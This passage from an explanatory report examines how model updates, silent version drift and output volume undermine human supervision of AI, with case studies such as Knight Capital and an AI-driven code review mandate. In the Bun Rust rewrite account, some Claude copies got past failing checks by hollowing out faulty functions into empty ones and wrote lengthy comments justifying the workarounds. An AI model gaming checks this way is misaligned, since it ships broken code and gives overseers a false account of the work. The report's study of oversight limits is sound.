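Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested how often such advice still works after a model is updated. They trained a model, generated advice for the people it rejected, and trained a second model of the same type on newer or corrected data. They then checked whether the second model would accept people who had followed the advice exactly. On records of bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, the second logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) would have rejected 97% to 98% of them, depending on which of two methods produced the advice. The second random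 forest, which combines many decision trees, would have rejected less than 1%. The second small neural network would have rejected 19% with one method and 91% with the other.

The models' accuracy did not indicate that the earlier explanations were obsolete. The logistic regression was 94% accurate on the old bail data and 95.4% on the new. The study's other results are less relevant to updates. One comparison used about 130 students in Jordan and a similar number in Kuwait, which is more like moving a model to another country than retraining it.

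Part of the reason is that these methods look for the *smallest* change that would reverse the decision. The advice takes people only just past the model's threshold, and a slight shift of the threshold puts them back on the wrong side. Rawal and colleagues calculate the effect for a linear model, assuming that the distances by which people clear the threshold follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/ρ. If the threshold then moves against them by δ, the share of advice that fails is

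1 − e^(−ρδ).

Suppose pickers who follow the advice exceed the threshold by an average of two orders an hour, with the margins exponentially distributed. If the new model raises the threshold by one order an hour, 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 39%, of the advice fails. Advice that asks more of pickers at the start is more likely to keep working after an update, but it is harder to follow.

Advice can also fail because people follow it. A model might favour pickers who report few scanning errors, since careful pickers tend to make few. The pickers it rejects are told to report fewer errors, and they do so without becoming more careful. In the next round of data, the number of reported errors no longer shows who is careful, so the retrained model gives it no weight and rejects the same people again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, advice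 avoids this problem if it never tells people to change something that is only an effect of the quality the model predicts. Advice to take a course that makes pickers more careful could still work after the model is retrained.

Developers have tried to make the advice more durable. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, a method that looks for advice that would still work if the model changed somewhat. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) found a drawback in 7,020 experimental runs with ROAR and two similar methods. More durable advice tended to push people further towards the typical profile of those the model already accepts. That profile is usually the majority group's, and minorities had to change more.

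They suggest that the system's owner should help keep advice valid through updates. If a given piece of advice has a probability p of surviving a randomly chosen update, and the owner trains k candidate models independently, the probability that the advice holds under at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5 and ten candidates, this is 99.9%. But that figure is for one person, and the owner has to choose a single model for everybody. In the experiments, choosing the candidate that kept the most advice valid helped a good deal where about half of it would have survived anyway, and very little where almost none would have.

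### How much language models change between versions

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. People who had built their working habits around the old models complained, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying users. These people noticed the replacement, but their complaints don't show how well they had understood the old models.

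Several teams have since measured how much such replacements change. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, asked twenty language models to review scientific papers as if for publication at a conference. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, favoured accepting 82% of the papers in the main sample, while Opus 5.5, from September, favoured accepting 12%. In a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions, and no paper went from rejection to acceptance. Running either version twice on the main sample changed the verdict on only one paper, so chance cannot explain the difference. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews of the main sample.

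The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a further 57 papers. An editor who knew which kinds of paper the old version preferred could still have relied on much of that knowledge. But if she had learned that the model approves of most papers, and that a rejection is therefore a serious warning, that belief would have badly misled her. The newer version's reviews also listed more weaknesses, with a median of 27 per paper in a standardised form, compared with 12 for the older version. Another model judged that the papers' text supported more than 80% of the weaknesses in each version's reviews. Guo's study is a single-author preprint, and he had yet to compare the models' verdicts with the conference's decisions.

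Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, looked for changes that average scores hide. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted a change on a question as reliable if it was statistically significant and the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average accuracy on difficult mathematics rose by 7.3 points. GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. After every upgrade they examined, the newer model did reliably worse on some questions in every test, including tests where the average rose.

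Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Routine work probably contains more questions that every version answers correctly, so the proportion of changes is likely to be smaller there.

Some of the changes are also less serious than they look. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy in following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 if the scorer ignored small differences in format. In an early and much-quoted comparison from 2023, Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June, largely because the later version put formatting marks around the code. A programmer could delete the marks, but a program that runs the code automatically would stop working, and its supervisor would have to find out why.

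Suppliers do not always announce a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A supplier may also change a model's behaviour without intending to. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. One fault misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, and another inserted stray characters into the output. Workers who noticed that the model had become unreliable were right, but they could not have found the cause by learning about the model itself.

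### Fixed versions and change notices

The simplest remedy is to keep the old version, which preserves all three kinds of understanding for as long as that version is available. But it also preserves the system's faults, so the planner's frozen food would still go to station 5. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can also withdraw it. Xu and Wu point out that suppliers retire models on published schedules, after which customers must move to a newer model or lose access.

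Even a version that the supplier promises not to change may start to behave differently. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes repeated tests of a Claude model whose weights Anthropic documents as fixed. At a low effort setting, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of the tests in June but in none of the later ones. Evidently, the software that runs a model can change even when the model does not. An employer that runs a model on its own computers can also keep this software unchanged, which makes a stronger guarantee possible.

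A change notice can preserve operating knowledge if it is specific enough. The planner would learn almost nothing from "Improved handling of chilled goods", but "The system now uses the temperature code and ignores the supplier" would correct her explanation. Chishti and colleagues observe that suppliers' release notes mostly describe general improvements and leave out the details that matter to a particular user. Suppliers may not know those details. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a general way to predict which individual answers an update will make worse and did not find one. Suppliers can describe the changes they intended, but someone has to test the updated system to find any others.

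### Testing the update and retraining the staff

The planner's employer could run both versions on last month's orders before switching. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends a simple measure for such comparisons, the probability that the two versions choose a different outcome for the same request:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g(x) is the outcome that a version chooses for request x. In the example with 100 cases, D is at least 0.26, because the outcome must have changed in all 18 corrected cases and all eight new mistakes. The measure does not separate improvements from mistakes, but an employer can calculate it without knowing the right answers. The calculation also produces a list of changed cases, which is a good start for a training session.

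Chishti and colleagues go further, proposing that an employer write down in advance what the system must do, test each requirement separately, and refuse any update that fails one. In a small trial with 25 prompts, they found several changes in format that an average score would have hidden. They also report that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a possible sign of an unannounced change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could just as well be random variation.

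Retraining staff on the changed cases could restore their predictive understanding and their knowledge of where the system fails. It would restore mechanistic understanding only if someone had also worked out why the cases changed. Guo, Xu and Wu, and Rawal and colleagues all measured models, so their studies provide no evidence on how quickly workers can relearn a model.

Supervisors who learn only from experience may learn too slowly to keep up with updates. If one batch in a thousand contains a mistake, the planner sees fewer than two such batches a month. A vendor that updates the system every two months would replace each version around the time she began to see where it fails. Frequent updates do the most damage to what supervisors know about rare mistakes, which are most of the mistakes a good system makes.

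A vendor can reduce how much workers have to relearn by setting a compatibility target. Bansal and his colleagues did this by penalizing the new version during training for each mistake on a case the old version got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but can make it less accurate. In the example, a version that got 88 cases right, including 79 of the original 80, might serve an experienced worker better than the one that got 90. If she kept her old habits, she and this version would together be right 79 + 18 = 97 times instead of 90. A compatibility target protects operating knowledge and much of a worker's ability to predict when the system will be right, but it doesn't help with mechanistic understanding.

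### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulators have the most developed procedure for controlling updates. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a significant change. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it can instead ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device.

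According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: a description of the permitted changes, a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria each change must meet, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 machine learning-enabled devices authorised in 2024, of which only 28 (16.7%) had a plan.

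Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has gone through the procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the software's approved plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). The manufacturer also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

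These requirements are sensible for patient safety, but they do not directly protect what doctors have learned about the device. Suppose the old and new versions of a device each detect a disease in 90 of the same 100 patients who have it, but the new version misses a different ten. Sensitivity is still 90%, but the new version detects the disease in only 80 of the 90 patients in whom the old one did, a compatibility of 0.89. A doctor who knew which scans to double-check is now checking the wrong ones. Comparing subgroups would reveal this only if the new mistakes were concentrated in a group the manufacturer examined.

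The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance, and that the law does not specify how detailed this definition must be. Under both sets of rules, a manufacturer could add a limit on new mistakes to its criteria and give users a list of typical cases where the old and new versions give different answers. The manufacturer already has to run many of the necessary comparisons.

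## When the system works faster than people can follow

Even if the vendor never changed the planner's system again and explained it clearly to her, she might not keep up with it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But the machine might finish its task long before they understood it, and their criticism would come too late. He concluded that to prevent disasters, people's understanding of a machine has to develop as fast as its performance.

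Wiener did not think a stop button was enough. He compared the supervisor to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls because he gets no feedback from them about his body's position. A supervisor may likewise be able to stop a machine but not realize in time that she should.

Only some of Wiener's examples are about speed. A driver who cannot brake before the car hits a wall has too little time. Wiener also imagines the owner of an automatic bottle factory who goes bankrupt because he did not stop production six months earlier. He had plenty of time, but he did not know that the bottles wouldn't sell. He needed better sales figures, and neither faster reactions nor a better understanding of the machinery would have helped him.

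Wiener's main concern was the delay before people understand what a machine has done. A programmer playing draughts against her own program, for example, may not understand why it gave up a piece until the game is over. Wiener also wrote that draughts programs had escaped their makers' fully effective control, because after 10 to 20 hours of learning they could beat the people who had programmed them. That seems exaggerated, since a programmer who loses to a machine can still switch it off.

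An AI system's speed limits a supervisor's control more directly than it limits her understanding. An engineer who designs airbags knows how they work, but she can't intervene while one inflates, because that takes only a few hundredths of a second. When critics say that people cannot keep pace with AI, they may mean that a supervisor has too little time to react to a single event, or that she could check any one output but not all of them. The second problem matters more for understanding, because workers learn where a system fails largely by examining its outputs.

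### Reaction time

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do, and do it. She succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(interpret) + t(act) < t(harm),

where t(harm) is the time between the fault and the harm. Suppose a jam will push parcels off the conveyor in five minutes. If the planner needs one minute to notice it, two to find the right section and ten seconds to stop it, she is in time. With the slowly thawing frozen food she has days, but she fails because she doesn't notice anything.

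*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, reports how long 26 people needed to take over from an automated car in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. When the car signalled them to take over and there was no emergency, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres in that time. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been busy with another task.

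People respond faster in an emergency, but not necessarily well. In a 2013 experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to steer steadily again, so a driver can have her hands on the wheel long before she is fully in control.

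These experiments measured how quickly people could take over the driving, not how well they understood the car's software. A driver has to understand the traffic around her to avoid a stationary lorry, and knowing why the software failed to recognise the lorry would not help her in those seconds. Drivers in the experiments of Gold and of Eriksson and Stanton also received a warning. A supervisor whose system fails without one has to notice the failure herself, and she may have a poor grasp of the situation after a long period of monitoring.

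### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software placed millions of orders that nobody wanted. The software was not AI. Programmers had written its rules by hand, and the firm's own staff could read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The main events, in New York time, were:

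- **The days before.** A technician installed new code for routing orders on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, disused function.
- **About 8:00.** An internal system began sending staff emails about an error. It sent 97 before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30.** The market opened. New orders set off the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market because it could not recognise that it had already filled them.
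- **The next 45 minutes.** Staff searched for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight Capital lost about $10 million per minute of trading. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

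Knight's staff had far more time than a driver in an emergency, but they acted on a wrong idea of how the system worked and made the problem worse. They could have worked out the real cause, as investigators later did, but not while the system was losing money at that rate. This is the delay that Wiener described. To stop the losses, they only needed to know how to halt all orders at once, which is operating knowledge, and they could have looked for the cause afterwards.

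### More outputs than a person can check

Suppose an AI system writes 40 changes to a company's software every day, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check each one properly. The changes need 800 minutes of review, but her working day has only 480. She can check 24 changes, or 60% of them. The figures are invented, but any reviewer with more work than time faces the same choice:

| What the reviewer does | Changes checked per day | Minutes for each | After 20 working days |
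|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back what she has not checked | 24 | 20 | 320 changes are waiting |
| Checks everything faster | 40 | 12 | None are waiting |
| Lets the rest through unread | 24 | 20 | 320 changes are in use unread |

If she holds changes back until she has reviewed them, the delay grows quickly. A change that joins the queue after 20 days has 320 others ahead of it and waits more than 13 working days. Her employer will probably tell her to review faster or let some changes through unreviewed.

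Reviewing every change quickly may catch fewer faults than reviewing some carefully and leaving the rest unread. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a day to check 40 changes, four of which are faulty. She spends the first eight minutes of each review working out what the change is for, and then finds faults in proportion to the time left. In a 20-minute review she has 12 minutes to search and finds every fault, but in a 12-minute review she has four minutes and finds a third of them. On average, she catches 2.4 faults a day by spending 20 minutes on each of 24 randomly chosen changes, but only about 1.3 by spending 12 minutes on each of the 40. She also learns more about the system's mistakes from the 24 longer reviews.

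Hiring a second reviewer removes this limit, unlike the limits on reaction time, because two people have 960 minutes between them. But each reviewer then sees only part of the system's work, so they have to compare notes to recognise a pattern that runs through all of it.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer never gets tired. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may also have more AI to oversee. Still, a reviewer's fortieth review of the day is probably less careful than the first.

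Academic publishing has a similar problem. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that a single author can now produce more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle, though he did not measure this. He expects AI to eventually both write and review papers. He proposes that human reviewers mostly ignore the writing, because polished prose no longer shows that anyone worked hard on the research.

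### Code review after an AI mandate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a real case of this kind at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the code.

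The company reached its target in the tenth month. These figures compare the period before the target with the end of the study:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share labelled as written by AI | near 0% | about 90% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
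| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the increase in output. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact effect is uncertain because the company did not assign AI to developers at random.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

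The company's experience resembled the choices in the invented example. At first its queues grew. Later the slowest pull requests seemed to speed up again, but mainly because more of them skipped thorough human review. Those that got a human comment were still slower than before the increase.

Several measures of quality hardly changed. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss many defects, and code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later.

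The study did not test what reviewers understood. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, while a comment may concern only a variable's name. Even before the target, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. But developers learn about each other's code partly by reviewing it, and people now examined a smaller share of it. Reviewers probably knew less about each change than before, though only a test of their knowledge could confirm this.

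Even a thorough reviewer mostly learns what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, not how it works. The company had paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new programs to work on, which made large gains more likely. Other companies may see smaller gains and less pressure on their reviewers.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the engineer Jarred Sumner (2026) describes a project that produced code faster than one person could read it all. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026, Sumner had AI translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. At peak, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked in parallel and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line a second without a break would take 280 hours, more than the 264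 hours in 11 days.

Sumner checked the result in several ways:

- **Preparation.** He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate typical patterns, read over the resulting guide, and tried it on three files before starting on the other 1,445.
- **AI reviewers.** At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and their instructions told them to assume the code was wrong.
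- **Tests.** Bun already had more than 57,000 automated tests on each of the main operating systems. They were written in a third language, so they worked for both versions. Sumner merged the new code only when it had passed the whole test suite on all platforms, without skipping or deleting any tests.
- **Reading.** He monitored the work, compared many passages of the old and new code himself, and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

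The translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, a line of Zig both checked a condition and added a file to a list. The Rust line looked almost the same, but the Rust compiler removes such checks from the finished product, so the file was added only in the developers' test version. A person comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference, so reading every line would not have guaranteed a correct translation either.

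In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, objects to relying on the tests. He asks why tests that had let so many bugs through in the old code should be good enough for a million lines of new code that nobody had reviewed. "Nobody" is too strong, since Sumner read some of the code. Testing was also easier than usual, because the tests mainly had to show that the new program behaved like the old one. But Kelley is right that a program can pass its tests and still have faults, as the 19 that got through show.

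The new version seems to work well in practice. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found traces of it in Anthropic's Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Sumner's account is not independent, however, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and whose model did the translation.

He says that anyone who understands the old code will understand the new code, because the translation follows it closely. That is plausible, but it means his understanding came mainly from the years he had spent writing and maintaining Bun, not from the 11 days of supervision. An engineer who had AI write an equally large program from scratch would have no familiar original and no existing tests.

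Sumner did learn something about supervising the AI. Early on, copies of Claude interfered with each other's files, so he barred them from using the commands responsible. Later, some copies removed error messages by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify such workarounds, so he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He learned this by looking for patterns in the failures, which does not require reading every line of code.

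### What the remedies restore

**Slowing the system** gives people more time for each decision. If an AI system is limited to 24 changes a day, a reviewer can check them all. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, which gives traders time to find out what is happening. A pause restores control and can help people understand a particular event. But extra time doesn't make a neural network any less opaque, and the employer loses some of the speed it paid for.

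**Limits set in advance** can stop a system faster than any person could. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* gives the example of fuel-injection pumps, which work too fast for human oversight, so engineers build the limits into the automatic controls. Such limits are reliable only if the engineers can define every relevant situation beforehand. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a US rule already required trading firms to have controls against orders above pre-set credit and capital thresholds. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that Knight's risk-monitoring tool was not connected to the system that sent orders, so it could not stop them automatically.

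The planner could have her system block any frozen order headed for a station without a freezer. This would protect the food even if she never learned that the system relies on the supplier's name. It might also hide the fault from her, because no more food would thaw. If the system showed her a list of blocked orders, she could notice that they all came from the same supplier. A limit alone restores only a supervisor's control, but she can also learn something about the system from a record of when the limit was triggered.

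Sampling lets a reviewer study some outputs properly instead of rushing through them all. If she checks 120 randomly chosen changes and finds no faults, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of all changes are faulty, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time (0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.048). This is useful operating knowledge, but she can't get it by picking the changes that look easiest. Sampling doesn't stop faults in changes she hasn't read, and it often misses rare faults. If one change in a thousand is faulty, she has only an 11% chance of seeing any in a sample of 120, so she should check unusual or risky changes separately.

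When an AI system writes a program, a supervisor can test it instead of reading the code. Tests can run far faster than a person can read, and they let her predict how the program will behave in the cases they cover. They don't show why it behaves that way, and a program can pass every test and still fail in a case that nobody thought to test. She may learn more from writing the tests than from running them, since she has to decide what the right result would be.

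AI reviewers can keep up with the volume, but the supervisor then needs to know when they are wrong. Two copies of the same model may also overlook the same fault. Sumner partly dealt with this by checking what his AI reviewers found. An employer that relies on AI reviewers without such checks may catch more faults, but its staff won't understand either system any better.

Leaving people out of a decision is sometimes the safest choice. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course above Überlingen, Germany. The automatic collision-warning system told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller who did not know this told the first crew to descend. They followed his instruction, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people. Pilots still carry out the system's instructions, but the rules now clearly require them to do so even if a controller tells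 them otherwise.

Such a rule takes one kind of decision out of human control, but people still need to understand the system. A pilot who knows that the two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions also knows why disobeying one is dangerous. She can learn this in training instead of having to work it out in the seconds before a possible collision.

Leaving people out can also let an employer avoid a problem it created. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes a vicious cycle in which supervisors lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned, and the organisation responds to their slow or poor interventions by automating more. This is no concern for an airbag, since no amount of practice would make a person fast enough. But if the planner has become slow because she no longer allocates orders herself, her employer should consider giving her more practice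 before it takes away the stop button.

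## How much understanding supervision requires, in theory and in law

The planner's employer can judge how much practice and training she needs only if it knows what she is supposed to understand. Most researchers and lawmakers expect supervisors to know more than where the stop button is, which anyone could learn quickly, but don't expect them to follow every calculation, which hardly anyone could do for a neural network. They rarely agree on how much understanding to require between those extremes.

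### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can change what the system does, or at least its effects. A broken stop button gives her no such power, and neither does a right to object if nobody ever acts on her objections.
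- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and then do it. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A planner whose bonus depends on the number of parcels shipped may know that a batch is unsafe and let it go anyway.

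Understanding is part of the second condition, epistemic access, so even a perfect explanation does not ensure that the other three are met. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder supervisors. In their judgement, a more understandable system helps only with epistemic access, while training can help with all four conditions. They say that some of these judgements still need considerable empirical research.

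The first three conditions are also their conditions for moral responsibility. If the planner could not have known that station 5 has no freezer, she is not responsible for the thawed food, even though she could have pressed stop at any time. When an employer gives a worker authority without the necessary knowledge, the worker cannot fairly take the blame.

### What "suitable" knowledge includes

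Sterz and colleagues use "suitable" epistemic access to mean knowledge sufficient to achieve the supervisor's objectives. She will typically need to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. She can be unsure or even ignorant about the rest. They deliberately leave "sufficient" vague, because supervising a factory robot requires different knowledge from supervising a program that ranks university applicants, and they don't specify how much is enough in any particular case.

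That is reasonable for a general definition, but it gives an employer little practical guidance. A more practical approach is to list the possible harms and ask what the supervisor would have to know to prevent each one in time. To protect the frozen food, for example, the planner needs to know which orders contain it and which stations have freezers, but not that the system relies on the supplier's name.

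Some harms take more understanding to detect. Suppose the system assigns the most tiring aisles to older pickers slightly more often than to younger ones. No single allocation looks wrong, so watching the screen won't reveal the problem. Someone has to compare months of allocations, or find out which facts about the pickers the model responds to. Mechanistic understanding is most useful for harms like this, which no single output reveals.

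David Manheim and Aidan Homewood set a higher standard in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They write that a person who oversees a system generally needs to understand its inputs and outputs, its design and components, how the components interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change, mainly because oversight depends on detecting failures. A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first missed through carelessness, but more reviews do not help if nobody knows enough to recognise the mistake.

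This is a good reason to teach supervisors how a system fails, but a weaker reason to teach them its design. One of the paper's own examples, the speedometer, suggests that they don't need to know the design. A speedometer lets a driver judge her speed better than her senses do, even if she knows nothing about the engine.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide monitoring into steps that an employer can check separately. The relevant information has to be available, the supervisor has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. They compare this to detecting a signal in noise, a comparison that also helps to separate understanding from caution. Suppose 50 of 1,000 batches are faulty:

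| The planner | Faulty batches stopped | Good batches stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stops whatever looks odd | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 |
| Is told to be more careful | 45 of 50 | 327 of 950 |
| Can also see which stations have freezers | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 |

Signal detection theory measures how well someone tells the two kinds of batch apart with

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of faulty batches she stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good ones she stops. z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. In this invented example, d′ is about 1.7 in the first two rows and 2.6 in the third. Telling the planner to be more careful makes her stop more batches of both kinds but doesn't make her better at telling them apart, which requires better information or a better understanding of what she sees.

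### Dividing the understanding among several people

The knowledge needed to supervise an AI system can be divided among several people. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or stops individual outputs. In the systemic layer, someone looks for patterns across many outputs and can have the system retrained or redesigned. In the compliance layer, someone enforces laws and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides the AI's wrong reading of a scan, while a clinical safety officer watches for a gradual decline in its performance.

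Manheim and Homewood instead use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" for policy and governance or for checks after the event. A planner who stops a batch is exercising control, while a committee that reviews last month's mistakes is exercising oversight and has time to call in an expert. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux similarly distinguishes people whose judgement can change the initial decision from people who can only correct it afterwards, for instance by checking the logs.

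Under any of these divisions, the planner could leave mechanistic understanding to the vendor's engineers. She would need operating knowledge, enough predictive understanding to notice anything unusual, and a way to reach the engineers. The arrangement fails if she does not recognise a pattern as worth reporting, or if everyone assumes somebody else is checking. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. Their trials on four cases, including this one, suggest that the framework helps people spot gaps in their plans, but do not show that it reduces harm.

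The knowledge required also depends on how much an employer expects of its supervisors. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals. In the first, the supervisor only has to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, so she mostly needs to know the current situation. In the second, she has to find errors that the system does not report, so she must be able to recognise a wrong answer. In the third, the employer wants her and the system to do better together than either would alone, so she must also avoid changing correct answers, which requires a good sense of when the system is right.

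### Working with the system instead of watching it

Tsamados and colleagues doubt that a person can effectively supervise systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. These models process more data than a supervisor can follow and are poor at detecting their own limits. Their outputs vary, so she cannot easily tell what counts as abnormal. Designers struggle to build a screen that shows enough without overwhelming her. People who feel that the machine is in charge also monitor it less well and feel less responsible for the result. Since the paper appeared in 2024, companies have replaced the models it describes with much more capable ones, but greater ability does not make a model's work easier to follow.

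They propose teaming, in which people and AI work on a task together and change roles as needed. A supervisor mostly steps in when something has gone wrong, whereas a team member contributes throughout. Good teaming has four requirements:

- a shared picture of the task and of what each member can do
- clear communication, including about malfunctions and uncertainty
- commitment to agreed actions, so that deviations stand out
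- conventions that develop through working together

The first requirement makes teaming an odd solution to a lack of understanding, because calling the planner a teammate will not give her an accurate picture of the system if she could not form one as its supervisor. Tsamados and colleagues accept that this requirement is "arguably the most complicated requirement" for foundation models, because people cannot easily interpret or predict them. They also report that most experiments on teaming have used short simulations and games in laboratories. Supervision may become the main approach again, they say, if developers build more explainable models.

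Working in a team with an AI system could still teach people more than watching it does, because team members take part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment supports this for knowledge of the task, but not for knowledge of the machine.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe more exactly how much a person takes part. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program that can put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer, and here the outside source is a person. They distinguish three main arrangements:

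- In **trivial monitoring**, the person can stop the program but cannot otherwise change its result. The planner sees one finished allocation and accepts or rejects it.
- In **endpoint action**, the program asks one question that matters, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. The planner chooses among five possible allocations.
- In **involved interaction**, the program asks several such questions and continues its calculation after each answer. It might ask the planner whether frozen orders should wait for station 3 or go to another station when there is a queue.

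Each question shows the person something about what the program is working on. The planner would learn from the question about station 3 that the system takes frozen goods into account, which she could not learn from the finished allocation. In effect, one large black box becomes several smaller ones. But the system may also respond to facts it never asks about, and she would not learn of those from the questions.

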